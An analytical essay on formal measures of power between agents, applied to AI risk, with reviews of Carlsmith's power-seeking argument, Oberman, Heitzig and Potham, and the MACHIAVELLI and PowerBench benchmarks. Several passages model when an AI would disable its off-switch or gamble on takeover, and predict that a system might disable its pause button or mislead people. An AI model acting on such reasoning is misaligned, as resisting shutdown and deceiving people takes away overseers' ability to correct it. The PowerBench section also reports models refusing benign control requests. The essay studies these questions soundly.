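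A man who would be happy on every island but one should take the pole, which guarantees that he avoids that island, whereas the sail gives him a 5/6 chance of ending up happy. A man who would be happy on only one island should take the sail, which gives him a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Even if the islands are treated alike, which tool gives more power depends on whether agents are generally easy or hard to please. If rewards are independent and uniform, the average reward is exactly 0.6 with either tool, so a small change in the distribution could give either one the higher average.

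POWER can rank any two positions, but only after somebody has chosen a distribution of goals. This matters for domination because ruling people and living among them as an equal probably each offer options that the other lacks. A ruler can bring about things that nobody else can, but as Tarsney notes, pursuing power typically carries great risks and forecloses options such as a quiet private life. If we know only that an agent wants power in general, we may not be able to predict whether it will choose to rule.

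### Scarcity and obstruction

The opposing argument starts with the possibility that A gives B no weight. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If he is right, becoming more intelligent would not by itself make A care about B.

In the example with three routes, A could move into an empty room or build a new one, but scarcity can rule out both. If every room has an owner and there is nothing left to build with, he can gain a third place only by taking one. Some goals could use up any amount of space. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, and turned the planet into computers to do it. Empty rooms would only delay a conflict with such an agent, because it would fill them and then want B's.

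The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has developed the argument in more detail. As Thorstad summarises it, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

- it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents;
- people will have strong incentives to build them;
- building aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that people still want to deploy;
- some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans, with a large impact;
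- this will grow until humanity has lost its power entirely;
- that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith treats power over humans as a premise that needs its own support. He writes, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", so agents will generally have incentives to gain it, other things equal. This is plainly true of power-to, but extending it to power over humans requires a further premise, that people control things the agent needs or can stop it from getting what it wants. Both are true, since people own most resources and can switch machines off.

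The strength of this incentive depends on the agent's chances. Suppose B will switch A off with probability q if A does not interfere. A could try to disable the switch, but the attempt would fail with probability f, and B would then certainly switch him off. If A keeps the same options whenever he survives, and these are worth more to him than being switched off, he should try only if f is less than q. For example, if A expects a 5 per cent chance of being switched off when he does not interfere, he should try only if the attempt has less than a 5 per cent chance of failing.

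The model leaves out A's influence on q. A might lower q by behaving in a way that B trusts, and this would also make resistance less attractive. But a system that could disable the switch without risk would have a reason to do so even if q were tiny. Carlsmith has since emphasised how much the classic arguments rely on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, he thinks, the systems' choices become considerably more complicated.

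A can end B's power over him by disabling the switch, without gaining power over B. For example, A could hide the switch and leave B free to do everything else he did before. A would need to control B only if B could make another switch, or if A wanted something else from B.

### When an agent could have nearly everything

Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, defining absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option is better than absolute power for an agent that maximises expected utility, so the difficulty of ranking options disappears in that case. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive to such an agent.

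The risk that such an agent should accept can be large. Suppose A can make an attempt that will bring his POWER close to 1 if it succeeds, but will get him permanently switched off if it fails. Being switched off is a single state, so it leaves him with 1/2. If his present POWER is P and he wants as much as possible on average, he should try whenever the chance of failure is below 2(1 − P):

| Places A can settle in now | Present POWER | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
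|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/4 | 50 per cent |
| 9 | 9/10 | 20 per cent |
| 99 | 99/100 | 2 per cent |

An agent that already has many good options thus has little reason to gamble on taking over. This fits Tarsney's qualification that near-absolute power will tempt most such agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. He adds that in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything close to absolute power, knowing that such power is useful may not help us much to predict what agents will do. The figures in the table are also averages over goals, and an agent that knew its goal might have little to gain from more power.

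Even absolute power in this sense need not involve domination. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so deferential that each would go along with anyone else's suggestion. Each friend has absolute power over the toppings, because any of them could get any pizza by asking for it. But each has this power only because the others would defer, and would lose it if the others became stubborn.

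Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous if people want different things and won't defer to each other, because one person can be sure of an outcome only if others cannot prevent it. This is true when people share a pizza, but less clear when each person orders his own. In the example with three routes, A and B have different goals and neither defers to the other, yet A can move into the empty room without B losing anything. A does need B to be unable to keep him out of that room, but a rule that keeps each man out of the other's home would be enough for that, and it would protect B as well.

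If A has absolute power whether or not B cooperates, A dominates B, because A's abilities extend to everything B might do. A can bring about any outcome, including any outcome for B, so he can decide where B lives, what B does and whether B survives, and B cannot stop him. Near-absolute power comes close to this unless the outcomes outside A's control happen to be the ones that protect B.

### A lock that nobody uses

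An agent can come to dominate others with far less power than that, and without harming them. Suppose A moves into the empty room and finds a panel that can lock either of B's two places. He doesn't care where B lives, so he never touches the panel. A's POWER is 3/4 and B's is 2/3, as in the first row of the table of three routes, because B's POWER is calculated with A's actual behaviour held fixed.

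On Pettit's account, A has dominated B since he gained control of the panel, because he can interfere with B at will and B has no way to check him. B's present average of 2/3 depends on A remaining indifferent. If A decided to spite B by locking whichever place B likes better, B would be left with the worse of his two places, which is worth 1/3 on average.

By this standard, Pettit would accept that a sufficiently capable agent dominates everyone around it if nothing can check it, however well it behaves, for the same reason that he thinks the kindly master dominates his slave. But other people can limit A's command of the panel without reducing his strength. If B had a key that opened both places whatever A did at the panel, the lowest figure A could force on him would rise from 1/3 to 2/3. A's own POWER would stay at 3/4 as long as his goals concern only where he lives.

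## Measuring power between agents, in theory and in tests of AI systems, 2023–2026

When A finds a panel that can lock B's rooms, neither man's POWER changes, although B now depends on A's goodwill. Any measure of this dependence has to refer to both men. It could be how much A can change what happens, or how much B can still get if A tries to leave him with as little as possible. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) defines both quantities for a Markov decision process in which B is a person and A is an AI system that can only give advice. The same definitions make sense for the fisherman and the newcomer.

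### Dahl's measure over time

Dahl compared the chance that B does x if A acts with the chance that B does x if A does not. A Markov decision process has many actions and many steps, so the comparison needs a summary of a whole course of events. Oberman uses the share of discounted time that B spends in each state taking each action:

f(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × Pr(B is in state s and takes action a at step t).

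These shares add up to 1. Let f₀ stand for the shares when A does not intervene, and f_σ for the shares when A follows policy σ. A's power is then

Dev = the largest value of TV(f_σ, f₀) over all of A's policies σ.

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. Dev is 0 if A can change nothing and 1 if A can replace everything that would have happened.

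For a single decision, this measure reproduces Dahl's figure. If a lecturer can at most raise Jones's chance of reading the book from 0.01 to 0.99, the shares for reading and not reading each change by 0.98, and half their sum is 0.98. Over many steps, the measure also accounts for how long the influence lasts. Suppose the newcomer would gather crabs for himself every day, but from tomorrow the fisherman can have him gather firewood instead. With γ at 0.9, today makes up 0.1 of the newcomer's discounted time and all later days 0.9, so the fisherman's power is 0.9. If he can command the newcomer only tomorrow, his power is 0.09. If the newcomer would have gathered firewood anyway, it is 0.

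This measure is a distance, so unlike Dahl's M it cannot be negative. A father whose son goes swimming because he was told to mow the lawn has power on this measure, since he changes what happens. The measure also puts all kinds of response on one scale, which Dahl thought no valid formula could do. It does so by ignoring how much each response matters, so a day spent gathering firewood counts the same as a day spent in a cage. Culp, who tried to formalise and extend Dahl's concept and partly abandoned the attempt, lists three structural limits of the concept: it has no principled way to compare different kinds of response, it cannot represent a chain of means and responses without losing information, and it leaves unclear which actions and which controllers to include.

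The baseline f₀ is Dahl's missing probability p₂, extended over time. Researchers can observe how people work before they get a new AI assistant, but no one could observe Gary, Indiana, without US Steel.

### What B can secure whatever A does

B's power, in Oberman's definition, is what he can guarantee himself. If u is a goal B might have, and V_u is the discounted reward he gets when he follows policy π and A follows policy σ, then

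W_u = max over π of (min over σ of V_u).

B picks the policy with the best worst-case result. In the game with the hidden fish, the newcomer can guarantee 1/2 by choosing a cave at random. The guarantee is still 1/2 if the fisherman always uses the north cave, because it does not rely on him keeping that habit. The newcomer's POWER, as Turner and Stavrianos defined it, is 1 in that case.

Turner had considered a worst-case measure like this and dropped it. Oberman, citing Pettit, chooses it because the minimum covers everything A could do to B, whether or not A ever does it. With A at the panel, B could secure an average of only 1/3 across his goals, and the key raised this to 2/3. Similarly, the witness can secure more if a higher court will overturn the judge's unfounded orders, because those orders can then do less to her. The measure can distinguish the judge from the slave's master,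 provided the modeller includes the court.

One can also measure the gap between what B can secure and what he could get if A were absent. This separates TurnTrout's captive, who faces a dozen soldiers, from the man who faces a dozen falling rocks. The gap is large for the captive, who would live if the soldiers were absent, and zero for the man under the rocks, who faces no other agent. The captive can't count on a bizarre series of twitches to incapacitate the soldiers, because it would have to work against anything they might do, including shooting with their eyes shut.

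This gap misses the kind of power that Emerson described. The newcomer would go hungry on his own or if the fisherman refused to feed him, so the two figures are equal and the gap is 0. Yet the fisherman can have him gather firewood every day in return for supper, and Dev registers that. Capturing the newcomer's dependence would require comparing what he gets if the fisherman refuses with what he gets if the fisherman helps.

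### Two objections to POWER

Oberman sets out requirements for a measure of power between a person and an AI system, and argues that POWER fails two of them. First, the measure should not depend on a distribution over goals, because the person has one actual goal and critics have traced the conclusions of the power-seeking theorems to the choice of distribution. Second, it should reflect an agent's control over outcomes, not its luck. POWER is high in a state that brings high rewards whatever the agent does, even though the agent controls nothing in that state.

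The second objection is more serious for some reward distributions than for others. With independent uniform rewards, an agent with no choices has a POWER of 1/2, the lowest possible, so luck gives it no advantage. But if nearly all the goals in the average favour warmth, the reward for a warm cave might be uniform between 0.9 and 1. A man locked in that cave would have a POWER of 0.95, while a man who could choose among three places with independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1 would have only 0.75.

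Oberman avoids averaging by listing what a person can secure under every goal. One position is at least as powerful as another if it secures at least as much under every goal. Measures that respect this order, including POWER, agree on the pairs it ranks, but the order does not rank every pair. For example, a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel can each secure something the other cannot. Ranking them requires more information, such as a distribution of goals or one particular goal.

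Measuring power against a single goal can make the result depend on luck. A man locked in a warm cave who wants only warmth can get much of what he wants without controlling anything. Measuring him against the full list of goals would show how little power he has, because he can achieve very little under goals that favour being elsewhere.

### Agendas and wants

Suppose the islanders vote on building projects, and B can win a majority for anything that comes to a vote. A well is worth 10 to him, a path 6 and a bench 2. There is time to build only one, so he can secure 10. A then becomes chairman, with the right to strike one proposal from the agenda. A could strike the well, so B can now secure only 6. If A could strike two proposals, B could secure only 2.

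In general, taking policies away from B leaves B fewer options, and giving A more policies adds options that might be worse for B. Neither change can raise what B can guarantee, whatever B's goal. Oberman identifies Bachrach and Baratz's agenda control with this reduction in what B can guarantee, which occurs before anyone contests a particular choice.

Dahl's measure can miss A's power if the researcher picks the wrong baseline. Suppose B expects A, the chairman, to strike any proposal for the well, so B only ever proposes the path. If the baseline is B's present conduct, A's right to strike the well appears to make no difference. The baseline has to be what B would propose if there were no chairman. The same problem arose with New Haven's mayor.

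Now suppose A strikes nothing, but talks B into thinking that a well would be worth only 1. B proposes the path and is glad to get it. He can still secure 10 under his old goal and 6 under his new one, just as he could before A spoke. Only the goal he acts on has changed. His POWER is therefore the same, because it averages over the same goals before and after. Oberman accordingly places Lukes's shaping of wants outside his model, which holds the person's goal fixed, and remarks that the typical sign of such shaping is that the person reports no grievance.

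A modeller could include B's goal in the description of the state. Dev would then count a change in B's wants as a change in events, which fits Baldwin's view that Dahl's definition already covered wants. But to say whether B is worse off, someone would still have to choose whether to judge by his old goal, his new one or the one he would have formed without A. This is Lukes's problem of real interests, which the formulas do not solve.

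### Human power as an objective for AI

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI system should try to increase a measure of the power of the people around it. The system does not know or guess what anyone wants, so it has to consider many goals that each person might have.

A goal here is an event that the person either brings about or does not, and the measure starts from the probability that she succeeds. Because probabilities run from 0 to 1 for everybody, nobody counts for more by having stronger desires. A person's power in bits is

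log₂ Σ (probability of reaching a goal)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of reaching whichever she picks has log₂ k bits. Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability. With ζ at 2, a castaway who can sail to either of two islands for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If he can choose between two rafts, each of which drifts to one of two further islands on the toss of a coin, he can reach four islands with probability 1/2 each. The sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so he has 0 bits.

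The probabilities depend on what people would really do, including their habits and mistakes. Suppose a robot offers someone a row of buttons, each serving a different goal, and she is about seven times as likely to press the right one as any particular wrong one. With two buttons, she is right 88 per cent of the time and has 0.63 bits of power. With six, she is right only 60 per cent of the time, but the wider choice raises her power to 1.09 bits. With twenty, she is right 28 per cent of the time, and her power falls to 0.65 bits. Heitzig and Potham derive a formula for the best number of buttons, which here is about six. POWER would never fall as buttons were added, because optimal value assumes that she always presses the right one.

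If X is the sum inside each person's logarithm, the exponent that Heitzig and Potham choose for combining people makes the system prefer situations in which the total of 1/X across people is small. In the earlier example with tokens, A had eight places to settle and B had two, so the total is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625. If A takes B's last token, the total rises to 1/9 + 1 = 1.11, which is much worse. If A makes a new token instead, it falls to 0.61. No number of extra places for A could make up for B's loss, because A's term can fall by at most 1/8 while B's rises by 1/2.

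The measure is also higher when power is spread fairly evenly over time. Heitzig and Potham recommend that the system maximise it only "softly", often choosing good actions but not always the best one, in case the measure leaves out something important.

They work out what such a system would do in several situations. It would usually split resources equally between two people, unless a person's power rose steeply with the amount of resources they held. It would make binding promises, for instance by labelling its buttons truthfully, because people could then use it for whatever they wanted. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying; in one simple model, with a patient person who errs 10 per cent of the time, it asks twice. It would provide the means of self-harm only if it thought the person rational enough and unlikely to use them that way.

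Other predictions are less reassuring. The system might do research that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. If false expectations helped people cooperate, it might mislead them about how others will behave. If it could choose whether its own pause and destroy buttons worked, it would generally enable only the pause button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too.

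That last case shows that the measure counts people's power-to, calculated from what the robot will actually do. Heitzig and Potham assume that people act cautiously, as if the robot might take the worst action its promises allow, but this affects only people's behaviour in the model. A robot that serves everyone well and cannot be stopped could score higher than one with a working pause button, even though people could secure less if it turned against them. That robot resembles Pettit's kindly master. Heitzig and Potham reply that such effects occur only when they increase total human power, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. They also call for thorough independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

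In their small experiment, a person in a grid world stands behind a locked door that she cannot open, and the robot does not know which cell she wants to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. Reinforcement learning can evidently turn this objective into a series of helpful steps. But with only one person, the experiment could not test the aversion to inequality, and the robot had nothing to gain by controlling her.

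### What tests of AI models count as power

Pan and colleagues published the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023. It tests AI agents in 134 text adventures in which the player chooses how the story continues. A language model labelled the scenes, and the researchers used the labels to score how much economic, social and physical power each agent gained and how much harm it did. They found some tension between scoring points in the games and behaving ethically. The power scores mix the two senses of power. For example, a character can grow rich by finding treasure or by robbing a merchant, but only the robbery leaves someone else with less. Social power is closer to power-over, since it requires having other characters to influence.

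Later tests often measure power-to rather than power-over. *SysAdmin* counts access that a model acquires beyond what its task needs. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which tests what language models prefer in different settings, includes a group of items called "AI Agency and Power Concentration". In these items, an AI system gains unmonitored internet access, improves itself, or controls 100 or 100,000 high-end graphics processors. None mentions a person losing anything. The item closest to power-over, in which the model obtains 100 soldiers to guard its data centre, appears under self-preservation.

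Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, ask whom models help to gain power, not how much they seek for themselves. They define power as a person's capacity to obtain the outcomes they want, and divide requests for help into three types:

- In self-empowerment, the user gains power without taking it from anyone.
- In disempowerment, another party loses power and the user gains none.
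- In power grabbing, the user gains power by taking it from another party.

The benchmark has 576 such requests in English, set in workplaces, markets, governments and other places. The other party, called the target, is an individual, a group or a whole society. The user is new, established or dominant. No request names a method, so a model that refuses cannot be objecting to the means. The benchmark also has 192 control requests, which shift nobody's power but which a cautious model might decline for other reasons. One, for example, asks how a kind of scam works.

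Martorell and colleagues sent these to 24 models, 12 from American and 12 from Chinese developers, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. On 60 answers that people had also labelled, it agreed with the majority 88 per cent of the time. The average refusal rates were:

| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 3.1% |
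| Disempowerment | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | 23.6% |
| Control | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused requests for power grabs more often than requests for disempowerment, and requests for disempowerment more often than requests for self-empowerment. The refusal rate for power grabs was 6 percentage points higher than the rates for disempowerment and self-empowerment added together. Martorell and colleagues suggest that models may be resisting the entrenchment of power, but they offer this only as a hypothesis because the types of request might also differ in other ways.

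The high refusal rate for control requests shows that models often refuse requests that have nothing to do with power. The effect of scale is better evidence that they respond to power. Refusals of power grabs rose from 13.8 per cent when the target was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a society, and control requests showed no such trend. The user's existing position mattered less. Models refused somewhat more often as it rose when all three types were pooled, but there was no detectable difference within any single type.

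A second set of requests specified the nationalities of the user and the target. The odds that a model refused to help with a power grab were 16 per cent lower when the United States was the target than when an American was asking. But models favoured American users when nobody would lose out. These biases were small, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points between the American and Chinese sides, and the developer's nationality made no detectable difference to them.

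When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse roughly doubled for all three types of power-shifting request, and rose by 43 per cent for control requests. Each model also refused more often in some languages than in others, but these languages varied by model, so the differences largely cancelled out across models.

The three types resemble the ways A could gain a third room. Moving into an empty room is self-empowerment, and taking one of B's is a power grab. The benchmark therefore distinguishes gains that reduce someone else's power-to from gains that do not, which a score for wealth or computing resources cannot do. It does not distinguish between taking something from B and ruling him. A firm that wins a licence its competitor held and an official who wins the right to arrest her critics both gain power while others lose it, but only the official can now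 control the people who lost.

Martorell and colleagues measured only a model's first answer to somewhat artificial requests. Persistent users might get more help, and a refusal doesn't necessarily stop someone from gaining power by other means.

### When is power extremely concentrated?

Definitions of extreme power concentration differ on what has to happen to everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme in terms of shares, with one country, company or even person holding almost all global power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines the centralisation of power by AI as a concentration of power and resources that leads to unequal benefits and greater inequality. One comment in the survey takes the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, a US stock index, as proof that centralisation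 is already happening. That share shows where investors expect profits, but it doesn't show who controls whom.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours with figures up to September 2025, treats power as extremely concentrated when a small number of people can make all the important decisions about the future. Automation might first put most of the ability to earn money and carry out large projects in a few hands. Existing laws and institutions might then limit that ability, or it might turn into political power through a coup, enormous wealth, or the loss of other people's ability to understand what is going on. Seizing one government would not necessarily be enough, because no government today makes all the important decisions. The profile also accepts that people might be far richer than today and still have no say. In the terms used here, their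 power-to could grow while others gained nearly complete power over them.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts Weber's definition of power to mean an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". The word "including" makes this broader than Weber's version, since it also covers the castaway who catches a fish. In their definition of extreme concentration, a small group must also use the power it gets from AI to severely disempower a majority, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

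To see how much these differences matter, suppose ten islanders each own two places to settle, and one of them, A, builds 980 more for himself. He now owns 982 of the 1,000 places, and nobody else has lost anything. Setting aside whether AI was involved, the definitions would probably classify his position as follows:

| What A can do to the others | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 80,000 Hours | Stead and Hobbs |
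|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because everyone's places are secure | Extreme, if places count as power | Not extreme | Not extreme |
| He could lock up their places at will, but never does | Extreme | Extreme, if this lets him decide everything important | Not yet extreme |
| He has locked them out for good | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme |

Pettit would see domination in the middle row. Stead and Hobbs come close to including it by defining power as "sufficient" to disempower people, but they then explain that the actor has to use it. 80,000 Hours counts the capacity even if it is unused. In its fictional scenario, the executives of two AI companies could seize control of a government council but never need to, because their systems already steer its decisions.

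Writers also disagree about who might hold the power. *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post by the profile's author, describes the danger as a small group gaining "unchecked power over everyone else" and says there is no consensus yet on how to think about it. Some people count an AI takeover as power concentration, while others treat it as a separate risk. Some worry about a single ruler, others about hundreds or thousands of people. Some expect deliberate seizures of power, while others expect economic forces to concentrate it. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* assumes that AI reliably obeys its operators and warns of states that no longer answer to their citizens. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat some AI systems as centres of power themselves, alongside people, states and enterprises.

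A large share of influence is not enough to establish that the worst outcomes will follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment from concentration has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Stead and Hobbs offer one explanation, which fits Emerson's account of power as based on dependence. Rulers have so far needed people to work, fight and help them govern, which has given those people some power over their rulers. If AI systems did all of this, rulers would depend on their subjects much less, even if the subjects were no poorer or less able than before.
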